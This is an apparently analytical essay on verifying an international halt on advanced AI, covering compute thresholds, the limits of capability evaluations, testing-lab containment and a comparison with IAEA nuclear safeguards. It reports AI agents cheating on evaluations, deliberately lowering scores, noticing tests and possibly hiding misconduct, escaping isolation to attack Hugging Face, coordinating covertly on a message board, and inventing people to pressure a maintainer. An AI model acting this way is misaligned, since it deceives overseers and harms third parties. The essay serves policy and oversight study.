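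Governments need to know whether existing models are capable enough to require such intrusive monitoring. A capability test can help answer that question, and timing is not a problem here because the models already exist. If owners had to submit their strongest old models when the agreement began, the CTB could test them on AI research first and monitor inference closely wherever they performed well. Before anyone ran the tests, negotiators would have to agree on the score that requires monitoring, because a government whose companies owned the best models would have a strong incentive to dispute it afterwards.

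### Letting computation choose what to test

Many researchers would combine the two triggers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select potentially dangerous models for capability evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring. An authority can't test every model, but it can use the size of a training run, which is known early, to choose which ones to test. The tests then distinguish the dangerous models from the harmless ones. MIRI's draft takes this approach for the larger runs it permits, as does ControlAI's licensing system.

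The combination can still miss dangerous models below the compute threshold, because nobody tests them. A small model trained on the answers of a much larger one might be just as dangerous in some field and escape notice. Aguirre's method of counting would help, since it adds the larger model's computation to the smaller model's total. Heim and Koessler also suggest research on combining computation with other measures, such as the number of users. Testing a random sample of models just below the threshold would take fewer resources. If several were as capable as those above it, the authority would know that its threshold was too high.

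AI companies were already using a similar design. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take specified precautions if its model reaches a specified dangerous capability, and to stop if it can't take them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, an early example, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the test results determined what the company had to do.

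These promises have become weaker where keeping them would hurt the companies most. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's equivalent rules did lead to restrictions. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, and it reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Two days later it began releasing a restricted version to selected customers.

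A restricted release may be a reasonable response for a company that wants to sell its model safely. Under a halt, however, a model with a prohibited capability would have to stay out of use, and probably out of further training too. The agreement would have to specify that consequence in advance and let someone other than the developer decide whether a model has a prohibited capability. It would also weaken the reason for Anthropic's change of policy, because competitors would have to stop under the same conditions. Each company and government would still want evidence that its rivals had stopped, and for that they would need to count chips again.

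## What a capability test can and cannot prove

An agreement that forbids a capability needs somebody to certify that models lack it, which is much harder than showing that a model has it. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it can break into that network, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time they gave it.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who both worked at MIRI, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. Their reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers brought out everything the model can do. They argue that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit.

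When researchers first tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on a set of memory errors in software, it exploited only 5 per cent of them. Another team, Project Naptime, then ran the same model inside a program better suited to the task. It exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An inspector using the original set-up would have judged the model almost incapable of this kind of attack.

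### What a certificate would assume

Suppose the CTB wanted to certify that a model cannot break into well-defended networks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind such a finding and ask which of them anyone can currently justify. Spelled out, the certificate would need all of these to be true:

- The testers thought of every way in which the model could do the forbidden thing.
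- The test tasks stand for the real danger, so that a model that fails them could not succeed at the real thing by another route.
- The testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability.
- The model did its best.
- The result still holds after later changes to the model or its tools.

Barnett and Thiergart think some of this may be justifiable when the worry is people misusing a model. The testers then only have to be better than those people at finding dangerous uses, and they can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. There is no such comparison for an AI acting on its own. It might find methods that no human tester considered, so the testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities. A ban on superintelligence mostly concerns this harder case.

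They propose that regulators make developers publish and defend their assumptions, with outside experts as reviewers, and that development of high-risk systems stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also think that several of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would impose something close to a halt.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) takes a more flexible approach, which would limit reliance on a test to what its evidence supports. The evidence an assessor demands would depend on how severe an error would be, whether it is reversible, and what the alternatives are. The paper also accepts that people can be justified in acting before they have ruled out every rival explanation. That would help a treaty body that wants to pause a training run on suggestive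 evidence, but it wouldn't make safety certificates much easier to issue, because mistakenly permitting a superintelligence would be irreversible.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

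The three successes in April prove that the version tested could complete the attack. A shorter test could have missed this. If the true success rate was 30 per cent, testers who stopped after three attempts would have seen no successes 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Ten attempts would all have failed only 3 per cent of the time.

When a model fails every attempt at a task, testers can calculate an upper bound on its success rate. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound. For ten failures in ten attempts, the bound is about 26 per cent.

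| Attempts, all failures | Chance of this if the true rate is 30% | If it is 10% | If it is 1% | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% | 1% |

For example, Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, never finished the attack in ten attempts, so on that record alone its true success rate could have been as high as 26 per cent. It completed 16 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview, which is also informative because a model that regularly gets halfway deserves more suspicion than one that fails at the start.

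A success rate of 10 per cent would still be dangerous for the network's owner, because an attacker who can try 20 times would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time. To lower the upper bound to 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), so 300 attempts could use 30 billion tokens on a single network. Even then, the bound would apply only to that network and set-up.

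Small samples also make it hard to compare models. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with any true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. Two equally able versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least three successes 37 per cent of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. The better evidence is that the May version completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had completed it before.

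### Tasks that stand for the danger

A failed task is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the danger requires the skill that the task measures. AISI designed "Cooling Tower" around operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed the task in April, but it got stuck in the network's ordinary office-type computers, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

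Successes also need careful interpretation. AISI's networks have no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A success proves only the ability tested, so if a treaty forbids something broader, the parties could still argue about whether the model falls under the ban. Negotiators could reduce the argument by defining a prohibited capability partly through named tests. Two hostile governments could both check whether a model completes a particular network more than once in ten attempts, while whether it can attack a country's infrastructure is a matter of judgement. But a developer could train a model to fail the named tests while keeping most of the underlying skill,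 so the list would have to be secret or change often.

Whether testers can anticipate every capability they need to test for depends on what the agreement forbids. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that also learned from genetic data and might notice biological threats that people miss, so nobody would have written a test for them. Inspectors enforcing a ban on automated AI research would have an easier task, because researchers know what their own work consists of. Under a ban based on MIRI's definition of superintelligence, inspectors would have to foresee every way an AI might destroy humanity.

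### How hard the testers try

Testers miss some capabilities because they give models too few tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, gave up to 12 leading models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved the average score on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million produced a similar gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. Scores on two software tests and a medical test rose by between 0.3 and 1.3 points. The gains on the mathematics and knowledge tests varied widely between models, and the mathematics sample had only 12 problems. The effect was more consistent on AISI's own 71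 hacking puzzles, where all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

If the curve of results against budget flattens, testers have better grounds for thinking they have reached a real limit, but they can still be wrong. On the medical test, extra tokens made almost no difference, yet repeated submissions raised scores by 14 points. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe a flat curve as a property of their own procedure and don't rule out larger gains with other tools.

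McFadyen and colleagues' most awkward finding for a treaty is that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can increasingly understate progress. If the CTB compared new and old models on a small budget, it might conclude that little had changed and leave the training limits too high. It should compare models over a wide range of budgets, as the researchers recommend, though this will be expensive.

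The other side's budget matters too. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state. Under a halt, the suspected violator may be a state with tens of thousands of chips and far more reason than the CTB to find out what an old model can do.

### METR's three readings

Testers may also disagree about whether a model succeeded. METR measures models by their 50 per cent time horizon, the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

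| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. Its tasks don't give reliable readings anywhere near 270 hours, and discarding the cheating leaves several of the informative long tasks with no data. The interval for that case extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

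Suppose an agreement forbade any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's standard method and illegal under either of the others. A government whose company owned the model could reasonably argue for the standard method, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how to treat cheating as well as on the threshold. They would also need longer tasks, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. AISI has the same problem with its hacking tests. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest puzzles every time, so those puzzles can no longer measure how far its ability exceeds what they require.

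METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. The most practical answer to Barnett and Thiergart is that experts do make reasonable judgements about upper limits when they combine tests with knowledge of similar models, much as a doctor can be fairly confident that a patient won't run a marathon next week.

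An international verifier would find the method harder to use. Part of METR's evidence came from the developer, OpenAI, which had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Capability trends also don't always hold. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

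### Models that notice a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, reported that models were increasingly noticing tests. They studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before it had received any safety training. Over that period, the share of samples from alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not been trained on tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) summarises the result.

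*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes two experiments which suggest that a model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from a model's reasoning, it misbehaved covertly more often. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them, it did so less often. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also asked how far anyone can trust the 80 per cent of results in which the model did not mention being tested, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

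On capability tests, the same measure stayed at zero throughout, so the finding damages tests of how a model behaves much more than tests of what it can do. Among plans for a halt, it would weaken *A Narrow Path* most, because a safety case under that plan can rest on how the model behaves. But capability tests are not entirely reliable either. OpenAI found that a broader kind of reasoning, about how somebody might grade or monitor the model, increased on both types of test. Models have also sometimes deliberately lowered their scores, as Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported of GPT-5.

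Better training may hide misbehaviour without removing it. In one scenario that tempts a model to falsify records, o3 misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of samples before alignment training and 0.7 per cent after. The rate at which it reasoned about graders and monitors fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misconduct reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To distinguish better behaviour from better concealment, testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a visiting inspector with a copy of the finished model wouldn't have.

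### How long a result lasts

The two versions of Mythos Preview were weeks apart and had the same name. An inspector who certified in April that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower" would have been wrong about the next version by May. A certificate should therefore identify the exact file of parameters, the tools and the token budget, and it should lapse when any of them changes. Under MIRI's November draft, the CTB would not always know of such a change, because small amounts of further training go unreported.

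Testers could instead look for precursor capabilities. This works only if there is a large enough gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can show there is one. The dangerous capability might arrive between two scheduled tests, or together with its supposed precursor if one improvement produced both. Better elicitation could also reveal both at once in a model that had already passed.

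The doubt is reasonable, but it matters less under a halt than in ordinary development. When a company increases its training computation tenfold, its next model may skip the precursor. If everyone stays below a fixed limit, the remaining changes come from better algorithms, tools and prompts, which leaves testers more time unless one of those improvements is sudden.

### Accidents during testing

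In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal hacking tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The testers had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. By METR's count, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face.

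The agents were mainly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI had warnings before the breach of Hugging Face. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI already used software to check models' written reasoning for misconduct in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It believes the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

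OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in each incident, a Claude model reached the internet from or through another organisation's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The cause was a misconfigured test that should have kept the models among fictional targets. The three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a tiny proportion, but it is less reassuring that Anthropic searched for them only after another company's accident.

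AISI had its own incident that month, described in its *Incident Report*. It had given seven models a hacking challenge in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

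AISI stresses that its agents did not escape, since it had deliberately connected them to the internet. Of the three cases, only OpenAI's is strong evidence that models can defeat a barrier that testers intended to hold. Anthropic's and AISI's show that competent organisations can set up tests badly or judge the risks too late. AISI had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people. Its testers had set a technical puzzle and did not anticipate that an agent would try to solve it by exploiting a stranger's trust, which supports Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about whether testers can think of every route.

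### Containment in a treaty laboratory

Testers verifying a treaty would repeat the conditions that made these accidents possible. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they have to remove its safeguards, give it good tools and a large budget, and set tasks that it cannot solve. According to OpenAI, unsolved tasks and very long effort were major causes of its incident. Testing for the upper limit of a model's abilities is therefore probably the most dangerous kind of testing.

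The laboratory should assume that every model will try to escape. It should have no internet connection by default and should keep local copies of the software that a test needs. This would weaken some results, because a model may fail at tasks it could do with internet access. AISI now requires an active justification for internet access and is building finer controls that keep some realism. Where testers have to choose between containment and realism, a treaty body should accept the weaker result, because a later test can at least correct an underestimate. The certificate should state the restriction.

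Isolating the models from one another matters as much as isolating them from the outside world. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared service that supplied software packages. In AISI's tests, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. A laboratory that held the strongest American and Chinese models on shared equipment would risk letting them communicate, and each government would worry that the other's model might steal its country's secrets.

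Somebody must also watch each test while it runs, with the authority to stop it. AISI's unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the institute detected it on 28 July through general security monitoring. It then stopped the runs within an hour. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A treaty body could adopt the same rule. It should let the person on duty stop a test without asking the Director-General, and neither Council member should be able to veto the decision.

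An escape would also have diplomatic consequences. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. If a Chinese model under test at an international laboratory attacked an American company, a similar delay might leave the United States seeing only an apparently Chinese cyberattack for four days, under an agreement that allows cyber and military action as a last resort. The laboratory would need to tell both governments which models it was testing and when, keep records that would let them trace an attack quickly, and have a direct line to their security agencies.

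A model that escapes by defeating a serious barrier has shown an ability that *A Narrow Path* forbids, whatever it scored on its assigned task. The parties should agree in advance that an escape also counts as a test result, so that nobody can dismiss it as a fault in the laboratory's equipment.

Testers may at some point lose confidence that they can contain a model at all. They should then leave it untested, and the agreement should treat it as prohibited until someone shows otherwise. To make that decision, the authority would need evidence that doesn't require running the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it.

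## The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors count the material and never have to test a weapon. Aguirre wants an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Scher and colleagues base their Executive Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors and compare their monitoring of chips with IAEA inspections. If the comparison holds, a halt could rely almost entirely on counting chips and measuring computation, and capability tests would matter little.

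### How nuclear safeguards work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for their safeguards agreements, gives the objective as the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

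A state first declares its nuclear material in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It must then report each change in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happens. The full procedures apply to uranium only once it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they don't cover ore. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use.

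Inspectors then audit the accounts, a method the IAEA calls material accountancy. If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, its books should show 110 kg. If measurements find 109.2 kg, the missing 0.8 kg is "material unaccounted for". A small gap may only be measurement error, so the IAEA has to state how accurate its figure is. In a large plant that handled 8,000 kg in a year, with measurements accurate to 1 per cent, 80 kg could disappear without clearly showing up in the accounts.

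The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
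| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times help determine how often inspectors need to check a site. If a state could make bomb parts from stolen plutonium metal in ten days, a yearly visit would usually come too late. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that they assume the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and assembled the other parts of the bomb.

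Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors also have to watch for tricks such as borrowing plutonium from another plant for the day of the inspection, or replacing stolen fuel with dummies.

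Routine inspectors can visit only agreed "strategic points" and read the records. They give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they can make some visits unannounced. To go beyond these points, the IAEA can request a special inspection, but it must consult the state and obtain its agreement. If the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without delay.

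The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved as a model in 1997, gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. Once a state has accepted the protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but only if it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols. In a statement to the Board, the EU said that 75 states had a broader conclusion and that evaluations were continuing for another 63.

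### Matching safeguards to an AI halt

Most of this system has a counterpart in MIRI's November draft:

| Nuclear safeguards | AI halt | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of material | Register of chips | Serial numbers make chips easier to count |
| Material accountancy | Compute accounting | Misused chips are still there at the next count |
| Significant quantity | Limit on training | Better algorithms make the limit out of date |
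| Time to make bomb parts | Time to finish an illegal run | A large data centre needs only days or hours |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on idle chips, cameras in server halls | A camera can't show what a running chip computes |
| Additional Protocol | Search for undeclared data centres | Small sites are hard to find |

Capability testing would also serve a similar purpose. The IAEA describes itself as an "objective international auditor" whose assurances help to dispel distrust, which could itself lead a state to want nuclear weapons. Under a halt, suspicion between the United States and China could restart the AI race in the same way.

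Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which often comes as a powder or liquid that inspectors have to weigh and sample. But counting chips doesn't show how they were used. If somebody takes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, it is missing from the next inventory, whereas 1,000 H100s used for a three-week illegal training run will still be in their racks when the inspectors return. Inspectors have a similar problem at enrichment plants, where they have to check that the operator didn't use the machines to make highly enriched uranium between visits.

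The IAEA's reasoning about time can be applied to chips. An H100 running at half speed performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, takes about 23,400 chip-days. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish it in just over two days, faster than any conversion time in the IAEA's table. In the 90 days between updates of the chip register, 260 chips could finish it, and 26 could train an old model further up to the limit of 10²³ FLOP. Periodic inventories are therefore far too infrequent, which is why Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring at every declared site.

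A halt would also have to cover places that nuclear inspectors don't enter. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine, without revealing classified details. A similar exemption would ruin a halt, because a military data centre can train the same models as a commercial one. MIRI's draft lets sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access, but doesn't exempt them.

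The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a halt, have little experience of being inspected in full. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA's conclusions cover only material in "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The United States and China chose what to offer for safeguards, whereas Iraq and Iran had to accept them on all their nuclear material. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would have to open every large cluster of AI chips on their territory to each other. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, is a better precedent for this mutual inspection, since it led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

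### What corresponds to a capability test

Nuclear safeguards do not measure what a finished weapon can do. The closest activity is laboratory analysis of samples, which can show what a material is and sometimes how it was made. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A capability test could expose a false declaration in a similar way. If a company declares a training run of 10²³ FLOP and the model performs as well as older ones trained with 10²⁵, the company has either hidden some computation or found a much better method. Inspectors would want to know about either. The limits of testing matter little here, because the evidence is the model's success.

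Capability tests serve part of the purpose that the significant quantity serves for nuclear material, which is to link an amount to a danger. In the 1940s, physicists worked out roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and plutonium's explosive properties have not changed since. The uranium figures in the IAEA's first glossary, published in 1980, are still in use. The danger of a given number of FLOPs does change, because algorithms improve, so someone has to keep testing new models to find out what a FLOP limit now allows.

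Scher and colleagues use START I, rather than the IAEA, as their main precedent for testing. During a test flight, sensors on a missile measure quantities such as acceleration and radio the readings, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Another country can pick up the signal but learns little if it can't decode it. START I required each side to share almost all the telemetry from its missile tests, along with any playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. The other side's analysts could then check the missile's capabilities against the treaty.

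This precedent supports sharing test results more fully than MIRI's Article XIII requires. Each superpower received the other's data, while Article XIII would let the CTB give governments only a summary. The precedent also shows that the raw numbers are not enough. To tell whether the testers had tried hard, another country would need the prompts, tools and software they used, which are the AI equivalent of the playback equipment.

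But a state tests its own missiles to learn whether they work, so deliberately flying one badly to deceive a rival would spoil the test. The CTB runs its evaluations itself, so a developer can test its model honestly in private and let it underperform for the CTB. Missile flights are also hard to hide from radar, while a model can be tested without anyone outside the building seeing it.

A closer equivalent of telemetry would be a duty on developers to hand over the records of their own internal tests. Developers run these tests to learn what a model can do, so they would find it harder to fake the results without wasting effort. Under MIRI's draft, the CTB could probably demand these records for new models, since it can request any additional documentation about a declared training run. A dishonest developer might keep two sets of records, as a dishonest plutonium plant might, but inspectors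 could compare the records with the chips' activity.

### Four premises of the analogy

The argument for verifying a halt as the IAEA verifies peaceful nuclear programmes has four premises:

1. Inspectors can measure the essential ingredient.
2. They know roughly how much of it makes a weapon.
3. Producing it is slow and visible.
4. Nobody can copy it.

If all four premises hold, inspectors who account for the ingredient can detect cheating before a weapon is built. The premises hold well enough for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. An AI halt has to control both chips and models, and the premises hold much better for chips than for models.

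Inspectors can clearly measure chips, as the comparison with the IAEA requires. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats a common description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can also measure a model's file size, but size is a poor guide to ability, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what they can do. Inspectors would have to test the models to find out how capable they are.

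The premise about a known amount fails for both, because nobody has built a superintelligence and so nobody knows how much computation it takes. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the threshold at which international rules would begin ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Some of this spread reflects different aims, but nuclear experts disagree far less. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, according to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025).

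Moore also notes that a state might be able to build a bomb with less material than the IAEA's figure, which is commonly mistaken for the minimum. He calls this an arguable "hole" in the system. Halving the figure for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often. He thinks the cost makes any change politically charged, because the IAEA is chronically short of money. An AI authority would face this dispute repeatedly. If efficiency tripled each year, the 23,400 chip-days behind MIRI's limit would fall to 7,800 after one year and 2,600 after two. By then, 29 chips would be enough to break the rule between two updates of the register.

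Whether production is slow and visible depends on what a country already has. A country that wanted to make its own advanced chips would need years, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. But a country that already owns 10,000 H100s is more like one that holds plutonium metal, because it can finish an illegal training run in days. Governments could restore the delay by destroying existing chips or replacing them with chips that can't train new models. Scher and colleagues considered destruction, but doubted that the extra warning time was worth losing the benefits of AI chips, because they think monitoring is feasible.

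Chips and models differ most in how easily they can be copied. Nobody can duplicate an H100 without a very advanced factory, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortage in the plant's accounts, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place, so accounting can't reveal the theft. The IAEA stops safeguarding material once it has been used up or diluted beyond recovery, but an inspector who watches a company delete a model can't tell whether another copy exists.

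Defenders of the analogy can reply that inspectors don't need to count models if they can stop anyone from making dangerous ones, and that a stolen model is useless without chips to run it. This works quite well for models that don't exist yet but is weaker for existing ones, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model if it is compressed to one byte per parameter. MIRI's draft would not require monitoring a cluster of that size. If an existing model turned out to be dangerous to run, inspectors could not tell who was running it by counting chips, and only testing would have shown that it was dangerous.

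### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA while it was secretly trying to build nuclear weapons. At the time, the IAEA concentrated on the material that states declared, and the accounts for that material could balance while Iraq pursued its secret programme. The extent of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA cites this discovery, along with later events in North Korea, as proof that verification must also look for undeclared material and activities.

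A halt that relied on testing declared models would repeat the IAEA's early mistake of checking mainly what states declared. MIRI's draft includes a search for hidden chips from the start, whereas the IAEA had to persuade states to accept the Additional Protocol one by one.

In North Korea verification worked, but other states failed to agree on a response that would stop the programme. Samples that inspectors took in 1992 contradicted the country's declaration, and intelligence from another country pointed to places where North Korea might be hiding evidence of plutonium production. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

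MIRI's draft would make it easier for China and the United States to refuse an inspection, because they could use their vetoes to stop it before inspectors arrived. Negotiators could extend the draft's presumption about illegal training runs to any government that blocks an inspection. A government could still keep inspectors out, but it would know the consequence in advance.

The North Korean case also shows how much inspectors depend on national intelligence. Scher and colleagues note that satellite images and documents from member states helped the IAEA investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium. They don't want the CTB to have its own spies, because that would be unprecedented for an international body and because governments already have strong reasons to gather this intelligence. But governments choose what to share, and they can be wrong. Inspectors can correct a false accusation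 but can't force a powerful government to accept their findings. In early 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, and the United States invaded anyway.

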